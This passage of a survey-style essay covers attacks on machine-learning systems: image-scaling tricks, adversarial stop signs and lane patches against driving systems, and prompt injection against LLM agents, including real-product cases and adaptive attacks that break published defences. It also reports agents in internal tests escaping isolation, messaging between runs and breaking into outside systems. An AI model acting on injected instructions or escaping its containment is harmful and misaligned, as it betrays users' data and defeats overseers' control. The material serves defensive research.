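A model failure is a wrong output for the input the model received. A system failure is a harmful outcome of the whole system, such as a car driving past a stop sign. Either can occur without the other. If malware removes the sign from the camera image before the detector receives it, the system can fail even though the model's output is correct for its input. If the detector instead misses a sign in three frames out of thirty, the model has failed, but the car will probably still stop because the detector found the sign in the other 27.

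Robust accuracy counts only model failures, so it can overstate or understate the danger to a system. Experiments on image scaling and on cars give some idea of how large the error can be.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Preprocessing often shrinks a picture to the size that a classifier accepts, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) exploited this step with a picture that shows a sheep at 672 by 224 pixels but a wolf when shrunk to 224 by 224. A classifier received the shrunken picture and correctly labelled it "White Wolf".

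The trick works because many scaling programs ignore most of the pixels. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies only the pixels at regular intervals. Suppose a program halves the width and height of a small grey picture by keeping one pixel in four (shown in bold). Every pixel was light grey (200) until an attacker changed two of them to dark grey (40).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
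|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **40** | 200 | **200** | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | **200** | 200 | **40** | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The small picture is a high-contrast checkerboard, with 40 and 200 in its first row and 200 and 40 in its second. The large picture is still plain grey apart from two dots. A person would notice dots in a picture this tiny, but a program that shrinks a photograph tenfold in each direction may keep only one pixel in a hundred, and changes scattered that thinly are hard to see.

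For real photographs, Xiao and colleagues let a computer find the changes. If S is the sheep, T the small picture of the wolf and δ the change to the sheep, the computer solves

minimise ‖δ‖, provided that no pixel of scale(S + δ) differs from T by more than ε.

Here ε limits how far the shrunken picture can differ from the picture of the wolf, not the size of δ. Xiao and colleagues set ε at 1 per cent of the largest pixel value.

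The attacker has to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model. To attack cloud services that disclosed neither, Xiao and colleagues tried 100 sizes with each of six common methods. Each test picture hid four animals, and each animal would appear only under one combination of size and method, so 150 pictures covered all 600 combinations. They then hid a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu's, Aliyun's and Tencent's services labelled every photograph a sheep or a goat, and Microsoft's tagged more than 60 per cent as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

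Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which scaling programs are vulnerable. A program calculates each new pixel from a window of old ones. If the window is σ pixels wide and the program shrinks the picture by a factor of β in each direction, the share of old pixels that affect the result is at most

(σ / β)².

If the scaling window is 2 pixels wide and the software shrinks the picture by a factor of 8, the attacker has to change one pixel in 16. If the window's width is fixed, the attacker can reduce this share by uploading a larger picture. In a test with 36 people, participants missed most attacks on two libraries with fixed windows once the factor exceeded 5. Pillow, by contrast, widens its window as the factor grows. When it used its bilinear or bicubic method, the attacker had to change so many pixels that participants always spotted the hidden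 picture.

Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even against a network that resisted adversarial examples, because the small picture can be a perfect picture of a wolf. The attack belongs to machine-learning security by the access test, since anyone who may upload a picture can carry it out, but to system security by the flaw test, because the fault is in ordinary image-handling code. Xiao and colleagues produced a similar effect in web browsers, where no model is involved.

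One could fairly describe the scaling program and the model as a single function, and the altered sheep as an adversarial example for that function. But this description doesn't help anyone repair the system, because retraining the model would leave the scaling program unchanged.

Quiring and colleagues tested two repairs in the scaling code. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block, so in the example above the dark corners of the small picture would rise from 40 to 160, leaving only a faint checkerboard. Such traces no longer led the model to give the attacker's label, but they sometimes still led it to give a wrong one. The other repair replaces each pixel the program is about to use with the median of its neighbours, which would restore the example to plain grey. To defeat it, an attacker has to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood, at the risk of making the hidden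 picture visible. This repair takes extra computing time, which grows with the square of the scaling factor.

### Instructions that appear after scaling

Newer models can handle pictures of many sizes, but the products around them often still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company carried out prompt injection by hiding written instructions, rather than animals, in pictures.

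In the main demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to the Gemini CLI, a command-line program for Google's Gemini models. The program shrinks the picture, which makes text appear in a dark area. The model follows the text's instructions and emails the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The user never sees the instructions because the program shows no preview of the shrunken picture. The theft also depends on Zapier's default configuration, which lets the model act without the user's confirmation.

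Trail of Bits got hidden text through the scaling step in several other products, including Google Assistant on an Android phone and Gemini's web interface. To identify the scaling method in each, its researchers sent images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and examined the distortions. One product, Vertex AI Studio, displays the picture at full size, so a careful user who checks it sees a harmless-looking image instead of the scaled version the model receives.

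Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploaded pictures and avoid shrinking them. If a product has to shrink a picture, it should show the user the result. The company advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable. It considers the strongest defence to be changing the rest of the system so that text in a picture cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

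Later work supports the advice about scaling methods. *Chameleon* (2025) describes an attack that adjusts its picture after each response from the target model, and reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed pictures. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues used an image generator to build text into busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth. Area scaling and median filtering made little difference to their attack, probably because the text is in the coarse pattern of light and dark rather than in a few chosen pixels.

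The program that did help compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text appears only in the smaller ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 24 per cent and rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but it has to examine ten versions of every upload.

The attack depends on shrinking the image drastically. In an average of 59 per cent of cases, four commercial models failed to find the text at 512 by 512 pixels but read it when the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. When the image was shrunk only to 336 by 336, the figure was 6 per cent.

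Zhao and colleagues also gave the pictures to web agents, models that operate a browser. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of 300 trials but took a relevant harmful action in only 12 (4 per cent), compared with seven in the baseline trials. An agent based on GPT-4o, by then an old model, noticed the instruction in 30 per cent of trials and took a relevant harmful action in 11, compared with five in the baseline trials. Measuring only whether the model could read the text would greatly overestimate how often the agent obeyed it.

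### Code that combines several models

Many products pass the outputs of several models through ordinary code before acting on them. Evtimov and colleagues attacked deployed products and found that the vulnerabilities were often in this code, and that making each model more accurate would not remove them. For example, when one model's output feeds another, the first may let an invalid input through, and the second then receives data its designers did not plan for. Evtimov and colleagues give no counts and do not name the products, so it is hard to know how common such flaws are elsewhere.

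Researchers can inspect this kind of code in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, put a computed pattern, disguised as a dirty patch of road, in front of a simulated car. OpenPilot's model estimates the lane lines and a suitable path, and gives a confidence score for each line. The planning code then combines the estimates. In simplified form, with c for the confidence,

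steering target = c × centre of the lane lines + (1 − c) × predicted path.

This gives the car something to follow when the lane markings have worn away, but the patch lowers the confidence in the lane lines and bends the predicted path at the same time. In an invented example, the lane lines put the centre 0.2 metres too far left and the path is 1.2 metres too far left. With a confidence of 0.9, the steering target is off by 0.3 metres. If the confidence falls to 0.2, the target is off by 1 metre, even though neither estimate has changed.

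In the simulation, the car strayed by more than a metre, enough to enter the opposite lane. When Liang and colleagues restricted the pattern to 10 per cent of the patch's pixels, the car wobbled but stayed in its lane. They also noticed that the confidence dropped before the car began to drift, so the score that caused the planning error could also have been used as a warning.

### Stop signs that the car still obeys

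Ordinary code can also keep a model's errors from affecting the whole system. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence of this. Two well-known attacks on stop signs had no effect on a complete simulated driving system. The same group followed it with a fuller study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023).

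The researchers tested three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) against four detectors, in five combinations. They printed full-size stop signs with the adversarial patterns, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections so that the detection rates matched the measured ones. The rest of the driving system was realistic, with a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot. The car made ten runs at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour (40 to 56 kilometres an hour).

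The detectors missed the signs in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, averaged over the distance ranges. But wherever the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, it also stopped for every attacked one.

The tracker explains most of this. Apollo's, for example, drops an object only after six consecutive frames without a detection. At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres one of the detectors still detected the attacked sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. The chance of six misses in a row at that rate is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. Evtimov and colleagues had seen the same weakness in physical attacks on video, which often work in one frame and fail in the next.

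The highest miss rate, 71 per cent for RP2 against the detector YOLO v2, also overstates the attack's effect. In five of the nine distance ranges, YOLO v2 could not find a clean sign either, yet the average counts all those frames as successes for the attack.

Wang and colleagues then designed a better attack by considering the whole car. Earlier attackers had given equal weight to all apparent sizes of the sign when designing their patterns. But a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f depends on the camera, so it grows slowly when the car is far away and quickly when it is close. At a constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels wide as near 100, so the improved attack gives more weight to the smaller sizes.

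The improved attack also concentrates on the distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car stops. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, it cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign. Beyond the detector's range, the sign would go undetected even without an attack. The table compares the original and improved attacks and leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes failed to stop for a clean sign.

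| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, improved | Speed (mph) | Runs past the sign, original | Runs past the sign, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| | | | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| | | | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| | | | 35 | 0% | 100% |

The 10 per cent figure required an extra adjustment that smoothed the pattern. The original RP2 hid the sign in 71 per cent of frames but never made the car run past it, while the improved FTE hid it from YOLO v3 in 70 per cent of frames and succeeded in every run at 30 miles an hour. The detectors were different, but an engineer who saw only the two percentages would have had no reason to worry more about the second attack.

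Despite the zeros for the original attacks, some cars may still be vulnerable to them. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker settings and the braking force, the original FTE attack sent the car past the sign in an average of 18 per cent of runs, and only when braking was gentle. A published attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt caused collisions in 47 per cent of runs, and the team's improved version did so in 82 per cent. All these results come from simulations in which the attacker knew the detector's parameters and the car did not check its camera against other sensors.

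### Tests on commercial cars

In work presented in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested the stop-sign attacks on four real cars, all popular models from 2023 and 2024. They computed the patterns using public detectors rather than the cars' own. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park and recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign. This method tests more than the detector, but it doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

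Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent against research models in the papers that introduced the attacks. But the other two combinations hid the stop sign from one of the cars every time. One of them used RP2, which in its original paper had succeeded only 18.9 per cent of the time when transferred to an unfamiliar detector, so the laboratory figure badly understated the risk for that car.

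The memory that many of these systems have for signs turned out to be remarkably long. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed every time the system could detect it, while one who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p, and there are n independent opportunities, the chances are

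hiding a sign: pⁿ
creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding a sign succeeds about 3 per cent of the time and creating a false one about 97 per cent. A test of the model alone would rate both attacks at 50 per cent. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so real opportunities are not independent and the true gap is probably smaller. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for the memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

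Remembering signs protects a car when a sign is hidden, but makes it more vulnerable to false signs. To change this balance, a carmaker would have to alter the rule for remembering signs, which is a decision for the designers of the whole system.

### Attacks that take several steps

An attacker may also fool different models one after another, as Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose. They describe a self-driving car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, passing, slowing down, parking and standing still, with rules for moving between them. The attacker wants the car to reach a particular state, for instance to stand still, but can influence its decisions only some of the time. If an attempt to force an action works with probability α, the chance that the car moves to state s′ is

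α × (1 if the forced action leads to s′, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (chance that the car would have moved to s′ anyway).

Given these probabilities for every state, a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, finds the attacker's best action in each one. That action depends on the rest of the car. A fake obstacle makes a cautious car slow down and eventually stop, but a car tuned to keep moving drives around it, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

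An attacker may do better to target a model that is harder to fool if fooling it is more likely to lead to the system failure he wants. Suppose he wants to make a self-driving car stop. He can make it slow down with probability 0.9, but can then bring it to a full stop with probability only 0.2. He can make it start parking with probability 0.5, and then make it stop with probability 0.8. Ignoring second attempts and anything the car does by itself, the first route succeeds 18 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. An engineer who ranked the models by how easily they could be fooled at the first step would start with the first route, even though the second is more likely to succeed.

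Choi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real system, and it assumes that the attacker knows the car's states and all the probabilities. They leave open how a designer might redesign the states to resist such attacks. For example, requiring two sensors to agree before the car stops in a traffic lane would make a fake obstacle less useful to an attacker, but could also delay braking for a real one.

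## Prompt injection: an attack on the input, a defence in the system

Instructions that appear only when a program shrinks a picture are one form of prompt injection, but plain text is more common. An attacker puts the text in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and words it so that the model treats it as an instruction. The main targets are agents, which are language models connected to tools that send email, browse the web or run commands. Suppose a woman asks her agent to summarise her unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. If the agent follows it, the stranger gets her mail without learning her password.

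The stranger has only input control, since anyone can send her an email. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access at the time of the attack and puts this one in the group with the least access. He cannot prompt the agent directly, but he can change something that it may later retrieve. The redundancy argument does not apply to him, because he cannot overwrite the agent's output and has to get the model to produce the output he wants.

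Prompt injection belongs to machine-learning security by the access test. It also does by the flaw test, since a human assistant would notice that the instruction came from a stranger. Yet many researchers want to fix it outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Mihai Christodorescu, Earlence Fernandes and colleagues from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, presents their case.

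### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each step, the agent's software joins everything the model needs into one sequence:

input = developer's instructions + user's request + retrieved text

The model computes its next token from the whole sequence. Special markers usually show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model uses them as boundaries only because it learned to in training. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in an email from affecting the agent's next action just as the user's request does.

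Language models do not yet have a firm way to separate instructions from data. Conventional computers once mixed the two in similar ways, but engineers found firm ways to separate them. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so code that an attacker writes into a data area will not run. A database can receive the structure of a query separately from the values, so it will not treat a customer's name as a command.

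Robustness is hard even to define for such a model. An image classifier should give the same label for every δ within the norm bound. The sender of an email can write anything that fits in it, and the agent's output should change with the email, because different messages need different summaries. Ideally, the model would use the information in a message and ignore the instructions, but a sentence such as "the meeting has moved, please tell Anna" contains both. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by much the same group, adds that an agent can go wrong without obeying any instruction, for instance by copying a misleading example from a tool's documentation.

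### The argument for an untrusted model

The argument of the position paper has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers who adapt to a model-based defence have repeatedly got past it.
2. An agent has a surrounding system in which ordinary code can permit or refuse each action.
3. Security engineers know how to build secure systems from unreliable parts.
4. Therefore designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it.

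Christodorescu and his co-authors want work on robust models to continue, but argue that security cannot rest on it alone. They want a security argument that would still hold if someone swapped in a different model, though they do not assume that the model is hostile.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's own restrictions. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search that ignored the defence. Nasr and colleagues revised each attack in response to what the defended system did. They used several kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 people. The table gives the automated search results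 for some of the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for injected text | Over 90% |
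| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injected text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 per cent of the time. The detectors failed partly because many successful injections looked like routine office notices, and a detector strict enough to catch them would have blocked a lot of genuine mail. MELON depended on the attacker not knowing how it worked, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design.

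Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages, because the tests differed between defences. They also gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure the effort each success took. Their results show that the defences can fail, but not how much work an attacker with a small budget would need to do to break them.

### Models trained to resist

Newer models are much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. Attempts succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

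A rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt is less comforting than it looks. If attempts were independent, someone who made 200 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

However, the contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action to aim for. A stranger sending an email usually has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

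By the autumn of 2026, attacks carried over from that competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 agents that shared notes and studied one another's best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attacker had up to 320 tries to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless in themselves, so a model could not resist simply by recognising a dangerous action.

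The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the tests.

| Target | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

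Results depended heavily on the attacker. When the three older Gemini models ran the attack instead, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario. Training has therefore greatly raised the work factor, at least for the best models, but the next generation of models may lower it again by being better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround Google's models, so finished products should resist attacks better than the models in the table. Even so, they advise against relying on hardened models alone.

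A model that resists an injected instruction may still fail to finish the user's task. In tests with the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), 8.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, well below the average of 19.6 per cent. But the share of users' tasks it completed dropped from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent when the attacks were present. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work may therefore not need the model to follow the injected instruction.

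### Rules outside the model

The second premise holds more clearly for agents than for cars. A program can enforce the rule "send mail only to people in the address book" without understanding the mail. There is no such simple rule for determining whether a car is approaching a stop sign. Unless the car relies on a map, it has to interpret the image, which leaves it vulnerable to adversarial perturbations again.

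The position paper puts a boundary around everything an agent can do to the outside world, including opening files, running commands, using the network and saving information for later. At that boundary, a program called a reference monitor checks each requested action against a policy and permits or refuses it. The trusted computing base contains the monitor, the policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the agent from other programs, but not the model or most of its tools.

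Only a user, administrator or developer with the right authority may set the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. If an injected email causes the model to request a forbidden transfer and the monitor blocks it, the system remains secure despite the model's failure. The monitor must check every action that matters and withstand the model itself, much as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

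In their position paper, Christodorescu and his co-authors call for three mechanisms. One is a provable separation of instructions from data, which would prevent many injections. They concede that nobody knows how to build a language model with this property, and they expect persistent attackers to defeat every version that relies on the model's judgement. The other two mechanisms are meant to limit the damage.

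Least-privilege sandboxing would limit the agent's access to what its current task needs. Smartphones already restrict apps this way. But an app does much the same thing every day, while an agent's task changes with each request, so something has to work out the right permissions each time.

Sandboxing helps little once the agent legitimately holds sensitive information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an agent allowed to send email can be tricked into putting secrets in a plausible-looking email. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and tracking the labels. A customer list might carry the label "private", and a summary of the list would inherit it. The monitor could then block the summary from being sent outside the company while allowing other emails.

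Tracking labels through a language model is the hard part. The model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that its output carries every label in its input:

labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

If an agent reads a private diary and a public web page, the system labels everything it writes afterwards as both private and untrusted, even a restaurant booking based on neither. After the agent reads a few more documents, all its outputs carry the same labels, and the system blocks nearly everything. The position paper suggests measuring how much each input influenced an output, but this is still being researched.

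### Eleven attacks on real products

The position paper tests its principles on eleven attacks. Ten come from the published work of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and co-author of the paper, so they are demonstrations on real products rather than a sample of crimes. According to the paper's table, secure information flow failed in all eleven cases. The table below lists the other principles the paper's table marks, and notes where the written account of a case disagrees with it.

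| Case | Result | Other principles marked | Difference in the written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private emails leaked | Least privilege, complete mediation | None |
| Devin, ports | Agent's files exposed to the internet | Least privilege | None |
| Devin, secrets | Passwords and keys leaked | Least privilege | None |
| ChatGPT memory | Later conversations leaked | Tamper resistance | Adds least privilege |
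| Amp | Attacker's commands ran on a developer's machine | Tamper resistance | None |
| DeepSeek | Account taken over | Complete mediation | None |
| Terminal DiLLMa | User's terminal hijacked | Complete mediation | None |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details leaked | Human error | Names only information flow |
| Cursor | Repository secrets leaked | Least privilege | Adds complete mediation and tamper resistance |
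| Claude Code | Keys leaked | Least privilege | None |
| AI ClickFix | Attacker's commands ran | Least privilege, human error | None |

Tamper resistance here means that an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base. "Human error" is the principle that designers must plan for people approving the wrong request or setting a bad policy.

In the ChatGPT case, an app for Apple computers could store facts about the user in a memory that lasted between conversations. An untrusted document or web page could plant an instruction in this memory. The app then followed the instruction in all later conversations and sent their contents to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image.

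Three things went wrong. The app treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's wishes but let an outsider's text change it, which is a failure of tamper resistance. It could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it, which is a failure of least privilege. Private conversations reached a server that should not have received them, which is a failure of information flow.

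The position paper's text lists all three, but its table has no tick for least privilege, probably because the table is older. Christodorescu and colleagues had described the case in 2025 without mentioning least privilege, and their table matched that description. The fuller account seems right, because the repair they report was a check on which addresses ChatGPT may contact, which limits what the app can do. The check makes leaks harder, but does not by itself keep an outsider's text out of the memory.

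Going by the written accounts, least privilege failed in seven of the eleven cases rather than six, complete mediation in four rather than three, and tamper resistance in three rather than two. These corrections don't damage the main argument. A bigger weakness is that information flow failed in all eleven cases, which gives an engineer little help in deciding what to fix first. Almost any successful injection involves untrusted text influencing an action. Least privilege is more informative, as the Claude Code case shows. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its list of exceptions included one harmless-looking network command.

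### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts several of these ideas into practice. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the retrieved text, and writes a short program. For a request to send Anna a summary of the meeting notes, the program would amount to this:

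notes = find the meeting notes
summary = ask the quarantined model to summarise notes
send summary to Anna

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the privileged model fixed both before the quarantined model read the notes. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

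Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent assigns work to others. The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded and what share of ordinary tasks each model completed with neither CaMeL nor an attack.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks succeed, no CaMeL | Attacks succeed, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
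| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 71.7%* | 12.9% | 0.2% |

*Peters-Gill and colleagues' own average; the five rounded figures above give 67.6%.

The average fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, but two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite resisted attacks well even without the defence, perhaps because it fails most ordinary tasks and so often fails the attacker's tasks too.

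The remaining successful attacks all had the same cause. One agent put a summary of untrusted text into its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the summary reached the second agent without the label "untrusted". Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.

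On a separate set of 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL's task performance was comparable to an undefended agent's on AgentDojo, a test for single agents, so the reduction depends on the tasks.

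Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to plan before seeing any data. If the meeting notes turn out to be in an archive that nobody mentioned, an ordinary agent can open it, but an agent under CaMeL can do so only if its program already allowed for that.

With the strongest models, CaMeL led to many fewer completed tasks while stopping very few of the attacks in this test. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and results from such tests misled the designers of earlier defences. A designer who expects attackers like the one Kurakin and colleagues built has a much better reason to accept fewer completed tasks, because CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an injection.

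Even then the protection is incomplete. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in her inbox, and an attacker has sent a bill with his own account number, the program runs as planned and pays the attacker. Preventing this requires a policy on where payments may go, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies. They also relay a criticism that the interpreter sometimes keeps labelling a value as trusted after untrusted data has influenced it.

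### Writing the policy

A reference monitor can enforce only the rules that someone gives it. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a developer tells an agent to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The ideal policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but by then the agent has read comments that anyone might have written. Starting afresh would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

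Many rules are also hard to state exactly. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to a colleague, but a program needs a list or a test of what counts as sensitive. A language model could translate the rule into code, but the security of the whole system would then depend on that translation. The position paper accepts this and calls for translators whose errors have a known limit, but none exist yet.

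Some tasks also require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. For example, to use an unfamiliar service, an agent must read and follow its manual. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a web page that loads scripts from other sites, which browsers allow but restrict. However, an agent often cannot determine who wrote a sentence, while a browser can usually identify the address a script came from.

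In 2025 Christodorescu and colleagues concluded that for agents it is "unclear what the security assumption could be". Cryptographers assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and system engineers assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues regarded the language model as a central part of that base, but if a model refuses 99 per cent of bad requests, an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get one through. The position paper avoids this problem by moving the model outside the trusted computing base. Its assumption is that the monitor, the policy and the operating system work correctly, which engineers know how to investigate. But the policy also has to express what the user meant, and the paper leaves open how to check that it does.

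Another objection is that a sufficiently capable model will get round the monitor. The position paper discusses a case at OpenAI in which agents, with no outside attacker directing them, broke out of their isolation during internal tests with some safeguards off. They passed messages between supposedly separate runs and reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

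Christodorescu and his co-authors argue that the isolation was badly built because the service made unchecked connections on the agents' behalf and gave them far more access than downloading required. This is a fair diagnosis, but a defender of robust training could equally say that every successful injection shows the training was badly done. The researchers' better reply is that explicit rules can be tightened without undoing existing restrictions, which training cannot guarantee. If the monitor works correctly and an engineer removes one permitted action, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, whereas retraining a model to refuse one request may change how it handles others.

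### Whose instruction is it?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that either robust models or ordinary permissions are enough. One of them reviewed all 45 injection tasks in two widely used benchmarks and thought of an innocent reason for each. For example, changing the recipient of a regular payment may be theft, or it may be what a tenant wants after her landlord switches banks. A model trained to refuse harmful actions cannot distinguish the two cases from the action alone. A permission check cannot distinguish them either, because the tenant has authorised the agent to manage her payments.

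Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Siu and colleagues therefore propose that the system check at every step that the command came from someone entitled to give it, that the agent is still pursuing a task such a person approved, that the action serves that task, and that the information involved may be used in that context.

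They illustrate the questions with a help-desk agent investigating why a user called Bob cannot log in. The agent reads a log entry in which an outsider claims that Bob is an administrator. It decides to give Bob administrator rights, does so, and saves the claim in its memory, so it trusts him in later sessions too. Asking who wrote the entry would have stopped the attack at the start. If that check failed, the attack could still have been stopped when the agent adopted its new goal, when it changed Bob's account, or when it saved the claim.

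The disagreement with the May position paper is narrower than it appears, because Siu and colleagues think the classic security principles are sound and blame how designers have applied them to agents. Information-flow control could resolve their question about where a command came from. The questions about the agent's task are harder, because someone has to judge whether the agent's goal has changed. Current systems often leave that judgement to another language model, and an attacker who can get text in front of the agent may be able to influence that model too.

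## What attackers do and how practitioners draw the line

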